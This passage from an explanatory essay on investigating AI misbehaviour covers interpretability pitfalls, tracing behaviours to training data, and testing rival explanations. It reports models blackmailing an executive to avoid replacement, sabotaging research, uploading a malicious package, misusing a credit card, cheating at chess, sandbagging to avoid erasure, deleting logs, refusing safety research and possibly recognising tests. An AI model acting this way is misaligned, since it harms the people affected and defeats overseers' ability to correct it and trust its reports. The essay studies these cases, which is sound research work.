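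Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because several may be equally simple, and one extra connection is a poor reason to reject an explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing a wider range of interventions and reporting every explanation that passes. An investigator often doesn't need to narrow these to one. For example, to decide whether Opus 4.6 used a stored answer, the investigator doesn't need to know every step by which it calculated 491, as long as all the remaining circuits include the stored answer.

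### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The researchers had tested so many small regions that some matched by chance, and they had not corrected for this.

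Interpretability tools can fail in a similar way. The paper reports an analysis of a language network with random weights, which had learned nothing. Some of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) predicted this better than chance. Other researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on random networks and found features that look meaningful. This can happen because the text going into the network already has structure, and random calculations can preserve some of it. A readable feature may therefore reflect the text more than anything the model has learned.

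The remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. If the trained network gives a stronger result than all of 20 random ones, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. This need not take much compute, because researchers can randomise a single block of the network or shuffle the labels without retraining the model.

Beating a random network is a low standard, however, and the best comparison depends on the claim. For the toxic persona feature, a random network would be almost useless, since it could not give bad advice. Wang and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, with copies of GPT-4o that had the same kind of fine-tuning but on correct advice. The increase in the toxic persona feature distinguished the misaligned models from these copies, which rules out the possibility that the feature rises after any fine-tuning on advice.

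## How can a behaviour be traced to training?

Wang and colleagues knew which training had made GPT-4o misbehave because they had done it themselves. Investigators usually start instead with a finished model that behaves oddly, and have to search back through months of training on data from many sources. Even with complete records, they may find several parts of the training that could have produced the behaviour.

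### Weak and strong evidence

Suppose a bank's chatbot starts calling customers "captain". Finding examples of this in the training data is the weakest evidence that they caused the habit. A large dataset contains examples of almost anything, so investigators would probably find some whether or not the model had learned the habit from them. If investigators would find examples 99% of the time when the data are responsible and 80% of the time when the data are not, finding some should raise their confidence that the data are responsible from 50% to only about 55%.

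The evidence is somewhat better if the habit appears mainly in one condition, such as when the bank has told the model to be jolly. Investigators can then look for what distinguishes that condition, as Kepner and Tregoe recommended for faults in machines. But that instruction might lead the model to say "captain" without any special training.

Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If "captain" becomes more common from one checkpoint to the next, something in that stage of training is strengthening the habit. However, developers usually train a model on many things at once, so the timing of the increase doesn't show which of them caused it.

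A reward that favours the behaviour is stronger evidence, because training could have strengthened the habit through it. Investigators can compare the scores of paired answers to the same question, one with "captain" and one without. The reward might still be too small to matter, or another reward might have strengthened the habit more.

The best evidence comes from retraining the model without the suspected cause and comparing it with a copy trained the same way but with the suspected cause left in. If only the second copy shows the behaviour, the suspected cause contributed to it. Ideally, the developer should train several copies of each kind, because two training runs can differ by chance. Repeating the whole training of a large model would cost too much, so developers usually restart from a checkpoint saved shortly before the stage they suspect.

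### Where the goblins came from

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI started looking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem especially alarming until GPT-5.4 used the words even more.

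The first clue came from ChatGPT's optional personalities. The one called "Nerdy" accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses shows how much more often the word appeared under Nerdy:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.68 ÷ 0.3415 ≈ 78

The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as the average response elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly. But this concentration could have had causes other than training. Nerdy's system prompt told the model to be playful with language and to enjoy the world's strangeness, which might be enough to make it mention goblins. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

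OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to examine answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it favoured answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. Users' interest in fantasy games can't explain this, since each comparison was between answers to the same task. The reward may have favoured playful answers in general, which happened to contain more goblins. It could still have caused the habit, because reinforcement learning tends to make all the wording of a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that did not raise the score.

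This explained the goblins that appeared with the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared without it, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only with the prompt. When OpenAI tracked both cases over training, mentions without the prompt increased by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI inferred that the habit had transferred from answers with the prompt to answers without it. It also suspected a feedback loop, in which the reward made goblins more common in the model's answers and some of those answers were then used for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 did contain many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

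Transfer could explain the parallel growth, but so could a separate cause that made goblins more common everywhere. A separate cause is less likely because no other reward stood out in the same way. The evidence for the feedback loop is weaker, because the goblins in the fine-tuning data may have resulted from the habit without doing much to strengthen it.

OpenAI reported no retraining test that could settle these questions. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, but retiring it removed only a trigger and did not change what the model had learned. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. Although OpenAI never launched GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, the model mentioned goblins more often again, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex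 to avoid mentioning them.

A proper test would need four copies of the model: one trained with both the reward and the goblin-filled examples, one with only the reward, one with only the examples, and one with neither. Even this would not show where the model's first mentions of goblins came from, because reinforcement learning can only make a model more likely to use words it already produces.

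### The Russian replies

Examples in the data are more convincing if investigators predicted what they would find. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text descriptions. One prompt that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, the apparent trigger, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The descriptions also mentioned Russian before the model had reached the word "vodka". When the model switched into Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the descriptions referred to that language long before the model used it, and hardly ever to any other foreign language.

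The model seemed to focus excessively on identifying the user's "real" language, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers suspected that some supervised fine-tuning examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. To predict such a response, a model would have to detect faint signs of the original language in the English prompt. They later found training data that matched this description.

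This discovery is much stronger evidence than the goblins in GPT-5.5's data, because half-translated pairs are a specific fault that few datasets should contain. If the chance of finding them in a dataset that didn't cause the behaviour was 10% rather than 80%, the calculation used for the chatbot would raise a 50% suspicion to about 91%. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report retraining the model without the faulty pairs, so their evidence doesn't establish how much of the language switching the pairs caused.

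### Three possible origins of blackmail

Anthropic did much more retraining to find out why its Claude 4 models blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three possible origins:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged such behaviour.
- The behaviour was a side effect of other training, such as training for capabilities.
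- Safety training had a gap. It consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, so a model acting as an agent fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, probably including a good deal of science fiction.

They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. One piece of evidence came from a related test in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. We would expect this if safety training had attached good behaviour to the character called Claude and left the model's general picture of AIs unchanged. But misbehaviour was still quite common under the name Claude, so this can only be part of the explanation.

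The researchers also tried to change a model's general picture of AIs. They took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it first on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, none specifically about blackmail, and then on ordinary chats. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained only on the chats.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues put four versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning. Misalignment fell during training, even in the version that had received no special data beforehand. They take this as evidence against the first two origins. It does count against the first, because a reward that encouraged blackmail should have increased misalignment. But they used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training for capabilities caused the behaviour. To test that, they could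 have trained a copy only on coding and similar tasks and checked whether it became more likely to blackmail.

They also compared several datasets intended to fix the problem. Except in the last row, the figures are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Added training data | Misalignment |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
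| About 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar temptations, with responses that reason about ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewriting step | 19% |
| Documents about Claude's values, plus stories (blackmail only) | 65% before, 19% after |

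The researchers prompted the model with an added instruction to get responses that reasoned about ethics, then deleted the instruction before training on those responses. In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and Claude only discusses it. To finish preparing that data, the researchers had Claude rewrite each response to match its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's values and character.

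### What a fix shows about the origin

Training on good ethical advice might reduce blackmail whether the behaviour came from science fiction, a faulty reward or coding tasks. A reduction is therefore only limited evidence of the cause, as was OpenAI's repair of emergent misalignment.

Under the gap hypothesis, the behaviour comes from something missing in training, so investigators can't test it by removing the cause and retraining. The closest they can come is to add the missing material. Comparing datasets then helps show what was missing. If Claude had only lacked examples of agents resisting temptation, adding 10,000 of them should have done more than reduce misalignment from 22% to 15%. Advice given in ordinary chats also worked better than it should have if the main problem had been the lack of tools in safety training. Kutasov and colleagues did find that adding tool descriptions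 to safety training helped, even though the tasks didn't need the tools, but the improvement was small. Together, these results suggest that the training lacked good explanations of why some actions are wrong more than it lacked any particular kind of situation.

How widely a fix works also matters. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training, so the training had probably suppressed a symptom. The advice data improved behaviour in a broader set of tests, which suggests that it changed something many kinds of misbehaviour have in common. The improvement still does not explain how the model came to have that underlying problem.

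When Anthropic suspects that a particular training task has caused a problem, its standard procedure includes training models with and without that task. This supports a claim about the problem's origin much more directly than adding a remedy would, because it removes the suspected cause.

### Estimating what each example did

A developer can't retrain a model once for every example in its data. Data attribution methods instead estimate how a model's output would change if the developer removed an example or gave it a different weight. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, are among the most widely studied. For n training examples, the estimated effect of removing example z on the loss for an output q is:

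ΔL(q) ≈ (1/n) × g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

A positive score means that the model would be less likely to produce q if it had not been trained on z. g(q) and g(z) are the gradients of the losses on q and z with respect to the weights, not the activations. The Hessian, H, describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Roughly, an example gets a high score if learning it moved the weights in a direction that also made q more likely.

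A model with a single weight shows why this is only an approximation. Suppose it learns the average of 2, 4, 4 and 10, so its weight is 5. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 1 and the gradient for the last number is 5 − 10 = −5. The estimate is that removing that number changes the weight by −5/4, to 3.75. Retraining on the other three numbers gives 3.33, so the estimated change is in the right direction but too small.

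The errors can be much larger in a language model. H would have a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites others in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data.

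*Under the Influence* (2026) also points out that an example can score highly because it shares some feature with the output other than the behaviour under investigation. An investigator who asks which examples led to a goblin joke about tax returns may get documents about tax, which don't explain why the model mentioned a goblin.

Researchers can check an attribution method by retraining models on random parts of the data and seeing whether the method predicts their outputs. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes this test and another that needs less compute, which checks whether the method gives high ranks to examples already known to support a fact. Only the retraining test checks whether the method is right about cause and effect, but it can take a lot of compute. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, it took about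 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

Different methods can also trace the same behaviour to different training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Investigators can guard against this by choosing the method before they see its results and reporting every method they tried.

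### Filter and retrain

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* combines a method that takes little compute to find training data that may have caused a behaviour with a test that retrains the model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released its training data and intermediate checkpoints. One stage of its training was direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the accepted response more likely than the rejected one. After this stage, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when the user added an instruction about form. For example, it would write false information about a competitor if the user also set a limit of 50 words.

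The researchers collected 150 such requests. They ran the new, compliant answers and the old refusals through the earlier checkpoint, then subtracted the average activations for the refusals from those for the compliant answers. The difference is a probe, a direction in the activations that represents the change in behaviour. Steering the earlier checkpoint with this probe made it comply too, again only when the request included an instruction about form.

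For each of the 378,000 pairs in the training data, the researchers then subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted one. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the probe's direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response typically complied with a crude or sexual request that the rejected response refused.

The researchers removed the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated the training stage from the same checkpoint. Harmful responses to 120 new requests fell by 63%, and the model did no worse on tests of maths, following instructions or answering harmless requests. The behaviour fell less when they removed 30,000 pairs chosen by a gradient-based method or by a language model that judged how toxic the responses were. Once the probe existed, running it cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient-based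 method and $500 for the language model. The other two methods did better only when the researchers removed the fewest pairs.

This is strong evidence that the removed pairs contributed to a fault that nobody had planted, but they don't fully explain it, because more than a third of the behaviour remained. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the same pairs reduced the behaviour more, by 78%, and removing all the data written by four of the 20 models that had produced the dataset reduced it by 84%. But swapping the labels also gives the model thousands of new examples that teach it to refuse, so part of the 78% reduction comes from this new training and isn't evidence of where the behaviour came from.

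### Accidental patterns in the data

Developers combine many datasets, each with its own purpose, for post-training (the training stages after pretraining). Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that models also learn accidental differences between these datasets. They studied Tülu 3, another open model, which sometimes responds with unwanted code when a request contains formal words such as "elucidate".

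The tracing method TURF first has a language model list ten features of every prompt and ten of every response in the fine-tuning data. To investigate an odd response, TURF identifies what is wrong with it, such as unrequested code, and finds the 1,000 training responses most similar in that respect. It then counts the features of the prompts that led to those responses. The suspected trigger is the feature with the highest count that also appears in the odd response's own prompt. For the unrequested code, this was formal vocabulary, which appeared 831 times. One such formal word, "elucidate", occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

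A high count shows only a correlation, and a feature that is common throughout the data could score highly for any behaviour. Murray and colleagues tested one suspected trigger, the formula-typesetting notation LaTeX, by editing prompts. LaTeX appears in 23% of the prompts in one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets. Most responses in that dataset use algebra software that Tülu 3 can't run. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary maths questions without changing their meaning, the model tried to use the software 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because it made up the software's results.

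Murray and colleagues also investigated Tülu 3's habit of rejecting true facts. About 250 of its training examples answer a question by correcting a false assumption about an invention, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 had learned to deny true assumptions too, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers trained new models with different numbers of these examples, and models trained on fewer of them rejected true facts less often. A pattern across several models is more convincing than a difference between two, which could be due to chance.

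Adding questions about real inventions while keeping the 250 examples also reduced the fault. The model learned the habit from an imbalance between the two kinds of example, so neither result alone identifies the whole cause. In Kutasov and colleagues' safety gap, too, the missing training may have mattered because of what the model had learned elsewhere.

This tracing covered only supervised fine-tuning, where investigators can search a fixed set of responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses during training. Murray and colleagues found early signs that this stage can weaken or amplify habits from fine-tuning.

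### No single cause for Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic had to look in reinforcement learning for the cause of the most serious of its 2026 security incidents. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when Anthropic showed them the same tool outputs one at a time, without the rest of the transcript.

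The investigators found similar reasoning in training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it by saying the setting was simulated. In one case, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Most of these episodes came from computer-use tasks with faults that made the intended solution impossible. The websites in these tasks really were fake, and Anthropic suggests that so much training in simulations may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

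But the habit did not grow during training. A classifier flagged milder forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in reinforcement learning, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% late. The simulation excuse also became less common. This counts against the idea that the rewards directly taught the model to reason this way, although they could have slowed the habit's decline. Anthropic is also unsure how closely the mild forms relate to the severe form in the incident.

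Anthropic tested several Claude models on 12 scenarios that tend to provoke biased reasoning and scored the results from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, compared with about 2.4 for Claude Mythos Preview and less than 2 for the newest models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Several older Claude models averaged more than 5. The tendency therefore did not begin with Mythos 5, and an explanation has to account for why it remained common in that model while generally declining in others.

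Anthropic's best evidence about this comes from retraining. It took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and continued training with more tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries. Some of these tasks are impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure. The checkpoint scored about 5.2 and the retrained model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5.

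This experiment bears on a decision that Anthropic now considers a mistake. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind and another without them. It chose the second version, partly because it suspected that the tasks made the model lazy. Employees also found that version much more usable. The two versions also differed in a penalty for unnecessary questions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the tasks. The later experiment makes it likely that more boundary training would have helped. But the score was already high at the shared checkpoint, so leaving out such training afterwards may explain why the bias persisted, but not where it came from. Anthropic concluded that it could not identify a single root cause.

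In a separate incident in July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test by UK AISI. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly, so a cause specific to Mythos 5's training looks less likely. Companies that train their models in similar ways may have introduced the same fault independently, or it may come from something more general, such as rewarding models for finishing tasks.

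XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of being tested. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's retraining experiment, because it measured biased reasoning in simulated scenarios. The extra training may have made the model more honest about evidence, or better at recognising tests.

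## Why do wrong explanations seem confirmed, and what guards against it?

Two explanations predicted the result of Anthropic's retraining experiment. People who favour one explanation often stop investigating once a result fits it, even if a rival explanation predicted the same result. Psychologists have studied this habit since 1960.

### Three numbers and a rule

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule. The students had to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them. He told them whether each set followed the rule, and asked them to announce their answer only when they felt highly confident.

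The rule was that the numbers had to increase. Most students thought of something narrower, such as numbers going up by two. A student with that idea could try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" every time. Only six students got the rule right at the first attempt. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced a rule.

The six successful students tried eight sets on average before they answered, while the 22 whose first rule was wrong tried fewer than four. The successful students also tried many more sets that conflicted with their own ideas, and 15 of the other 22 had tried none. After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, 16 of the next 31 sets they tried still fitted it, and three students later announced the same rule again in different words.

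A wrong explanation can easily seem confirmed when investigators only run tests that would give the same results under another explanation. Suppose a team thinks a model cheats because it wants high scores. They give it ten more scored puzzles, and it cheats on all of them. It would have done the same if it cheats on anything that looks like a puzzle. To tell the two explanations apart, the team needs to try puzzles without scores.

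Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that the students' behaviour, often called confirmation bias, is better understood as positive testing, which means checking cases where you expect to find what you are looking for. A positive test can still prove you wrong. If Wason's rule had been "three even numbers", a student who believed it was "going up by two" could have tried 1, 3, 5 and learned that the idea was false. But Wason deliberately chose a rule broad enough to cover every set the students' narrower ideas allowed, so no positive test could prove those ideas wrong.

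For rare behaviour, positive tests are often the better choice. Let p(t) be the share of cases in which the behaviour occurs, and p(h) the share in which the hypothesis predicts it. Let z⁺ be the share of predicted cases where the behaviour is missing, and z⁻ the share of all other cases where it appears anyway. Then:

z⁺ = 1 − p(t)/p(h) + z⁻ × (1 − p(h))/p(h)

If the hypothesis predicts the behaviour about as often as it occurs, p(h) equals p(t) and the formula becomes:

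z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − p(t))/p(t)

So if the behaviour occurs in fewer than half of cases, positive tests are more likely to expose an error. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files in 10% of its sessions, and its developers think this happens in all long sessions and no others. Long sessions also make up 10% of the total, but only six in ten of them contain a deletion. In every 100 sessions, then, deletions occur in six of the 10 long ones and four of the 90 short ones. A positive test, which here means checking a long session, has a 40% chance of contradicting the developers' hypothesis, compared with about 4% for checking a short one.

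Investigators usually don't know in advance whether their hypothesis is too narrow, as it was in Wason's task, so they should also test cases where they expect nothing to happen. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated in puzzle settings and that changes to the prompt rarely stopped it. More puzzles would only have strengthened the impression that the model cheats whenever it can. When the researchers had it play against a human, the vast majority of the cheating disappeared.

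Klayman and Ha also describe a version of Wason's task that many more people solved. Tweney and colleagues told people that each set of numbers was either a "DAX" or a "MED", instead of saying whether it followed the rule. People ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated DAX and MED as two rules and ran positive tests of both. An investigator can do the same by naming the rival explanation and looking for cases that it predicts.

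### Explaining a hypothesis makes it more believable

People can become more confident in a hypothesis without testing it. Koehler's review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), covers experiments in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after explaining or imagining it. Koehler argues that people explain a hypothesis by temporarily assuming it is true, and that this changes how they see the problem, judge the evidence and look for more. Tešić and Hahn also describe the effect as a consistent research finding.

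This is a problem for anyone who follows Peirce's schema, because in its second line the investigator supposes that A is true and considers how well it would explain the surprising fact. If Koehler is right, doing this is enough to make A seem more likely.

People who explain a finding can go on believing it after learning that the evidence was made up. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes a 1982 experiment in which Anderson showed people data about firefighters. Some then explained in writing why a taste for risk makes firefighters better at the job, or why it makes them worse. Anderson then revealed that the data were fictional, but people who had written an explanation still tended to believe in a stronger relationship than people who had not. Writing a second explanation, for the opposite relationship, significantly reduced this bias,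 though people still preferred their first one. Explaining both possibilities before seeing any data worked equally well.

A team could copy that last version by writing down how both a scheming agent and a confused one might have produced an incident before anyone reads the transcripts. But Litchfield and Fan's own experiments suggest this has a limit. They gave people a case about employees stealing from a burger chain, without a list of possible answers, which is closer to investigating an anomaly. People who had to give more than one explanation were more willing to delay action and look for information, but having several good explanations could also make people feel they needed no more data.

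### Predictions made after the result

In 1998, the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term "HARKing", for "hypothesizing after the results are known". It means presenting a hypothesis that you formed after seeing the results as if you had held it all along.

Suppose a team tells an agent that its developer will read its logs, then counts how often it cheats. The team could explain a drop in cheating by saying that the agent is afraid of being caught, a rise by saying that it has recognised a test and is playing along, and no change by saying that it is confident it can hide its tracks. Because the team would have reported evidence of scheming whatever happened, its report should not change anybody's mind about whether the agent is scheming.

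It is fine to form a hypothesis after seeing a result, as abduction always does, but it is a mistake to count the same result as a test of that hypothesis. A team with 200 transcripts could read 100 for ideas, then write down what it expects to find in the rest before opening them. A coincidence in the first 100 would probably not recur in the others.

### How much should a result change the odds?

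Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, can be written in terms of odds:

new odds of A against B = old odds × P(result if A) / P(result if B)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It depends on how likely the result was under each explanation, so a result that was very likely under A may still be weak evidence for A.

Suppose an agent has deleted a log of its own actions, and investigators think it is four times as likely to have been confused about its instructions as to have acted on purpose. They clarify the instruction, and the deletions stop. Confusion would make this very likely, with a probability of perhaps 0.9. But an agent that had meant to delete the log might also obey an explicit order, so the probability under intent might be 0.6. The new odds are:

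4 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 6

The result raises the odds of confusion only from 4:1 to 6:1, or from 80% to about 86%. It probably feels more convincing than that because the investigators predicted it. The test is weak because the result had a 0.6 probability even if confusion was not the cause, and somebody who thinks only about confusion will never estimate that number.

The investigators could instead keep the unclear instruction and change what the log contains. An agent that doesn't know which files to keep should delete a harmless log as often as an incriminating one. That result might have a probability of 0.8 if the agent is confused and 0.1 if it is acting with intent. Starting again from 4 to 1, the odds in favour of confusion would then rise to 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

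These figures assume that confusion and intent are the only possibilities. Perhaps training has given the agent a habit of tidying up, so that it deletes logs when it finishes a task even though it understands its instructions perfectly well. Suppose this was as likely as intent at the start. It would also lead the agent to delete harmless logs:

| | Confusion | Intent | Tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
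| Starting odds | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of the result | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Product | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| New probability | 78% | 2% | 20% |

Confusion is still 32 times as likely as intent, but its probability is 78% rather than 97%, which illustrates the "bad lot" objection. The test was good evidence against intent, but it did not help distinguish confusion from tidying.

One more test could reverse the conclusion. The investigators could show the instruction to fresh copies of the model and ask which files it protects. The chance that the copies correctly include the log might be 20% if confusion was the cause and 90% if either of the other explanations is right. If they do include it, the probability of tidying becomes about 50% and that of confusion about 44%. Investigators who had never thought of tidying would probably have stopped before this test, 97% sure that confusion was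 the cause.

### Talking apes and scheming models

A likelihood ratio for scheming depends on how often the same behaviour would occur without it. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at UK AISI (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that many studies of scheming cannot show this rate. They compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Attempts to teach apes sign language seemed very successful at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. But researchers mostly wrote down the feats that impressed them, without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace videotaped every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange,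 with no grammar. He may simply have learned to keep signing until he got what he wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the research on scheming, including its use of anecdotes. Many people have repeated the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Fewer mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

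Summerfield and colleagues also object to missing or unsuitable controls. In one well-known study of sandbagging, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. That result is just as likely if the models were simply following instructions. For shutdown tests, Summerfield and colleagues propose a control with a harmless story, such as one in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. If the model wavers between desserts as much as between finishing its work and shutting down, the wavering is not evidence that it wants to survive.

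The criticism applies more to some studies than to others. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 often cheated at chess, because it tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games. They are less convinced by the 8% reported for DeepSeek R1, because the study counted some unexpected moves as cheating, and those could just be bad moves. They also give reasons to expect scheming, including that models learn from text full of human schemes.

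They also warn that most people who study scheming belong to a close-knit community worried about powerful AI, and may therefore overinterpret their findings. This possible bias is a reason to check their work, but it does not make any particular result wrong. Companies that sell models have an incentive to favour innocent explanations, so those explanations need controls too.

### Ten innocent explanations

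The ten alarming cases in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* seem to support the sceptics. Besides those already described, they include Claude Mythos Preview, which took aggressive actions that its users would not have wanted. Anthropic concluded that the model was too eager to finish its tasks. Another case is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often treated tests as puzzles that needed an unconventional solution, or as simulations where nothing mattered.

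The ten cases are not a fair sample, and the essay does not present them as one. It says the list is there to "beat the reader over the head" with the point. Five come from the researchers' own work and three from Anthropic's investigations of its own models. More importantly, the list includes only cases with an innocent explanation. If researchers had investigated 20 alarming behaviours and found innocent causes for half of them, the list could look the same.

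The essay also claims more broadly that when people have looked closely at worrying behaviour, they have largely found benign explanations. To support that, somebody would have to list every investigation before knowing how it ended, then count how many found benign explanations. The list would have to include cases like Anthropic's security incidents, which looked less innocent after a longer investigation.

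Some of the ten explanations are less reassuring than the word "benign" suggests. A model so eager to finish that it ignores the risks may well know that its user would object, which would make its actions misalignment by the essay's own definition. Other explanations are not firmly established. For example, Anthropic found only that Claude Opus 4.6 may have refused to help with safety research because it thought the requests were meant to trick it. The list shows that an innocent explanation is often worth testing, but an investigator can't use it to decide whether to start with odds of 4 to 1 or 1 to 4.

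### Was o3 really confused?

An earlier post by the same researchers reported that two edits meant to remove confusion stopped OpenAI's o3 from deliberately failing an arithmetic test, and concluded that confusion fully explained its behaviour. A critic who had worked on a larger study of sandbagging by o3 replied that such edits prove little, partly because models are good at persuading themselves that the user wanted what they did. The critic also made the opposite complaint to Summerfield and colleagues, saying that people extremely often object that "the model is confused".

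The larger study provided better evidence because it varied what would happen if o3 scored well. o3 often did worse on purpose when a high score would prevent its release or lead developers to erase its knowledge, but it showed no statistically significant sandbagging when a high score had some unrelated consequence. A supposed hint to fail would not explain that difference.

One of the forensics researchers noticed that confusion could explain this too. The prompt began by saying that the testers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed. A warning that a high score would prevent deployment conflicted with that sentence, but warnings about other consequences did not. The researcher suggested removing the sentence and varying the consequences again, and said in advance that similar results would be strong evidence that o3 cared about deployment.

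The critic already had such results, from 200 runs per condition. Many of the prompts without the sentence still produced significant sandbagging when the consequence was about deployment or lost knowledge, and none did when it was about something else. The researcher agreed that this answered the objection, and had already withdrawn the claim that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour.

The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. The critic claimed only that the consequences caused some of the sandbagging, while the researcher wanted to know whether they were a major cause. Both edits could have removed real confusion from a model that also cared about the outcome, but anyone who relied on the edits alone would have missed that second cause.

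The varied consequences are the kind of control Summerfield and colleagues asked for, and they are evidence against simple instruction-following as the explanation. They do not show that o3 wants to survive, and the critic did not claim that it does.

### What the safeguards can do

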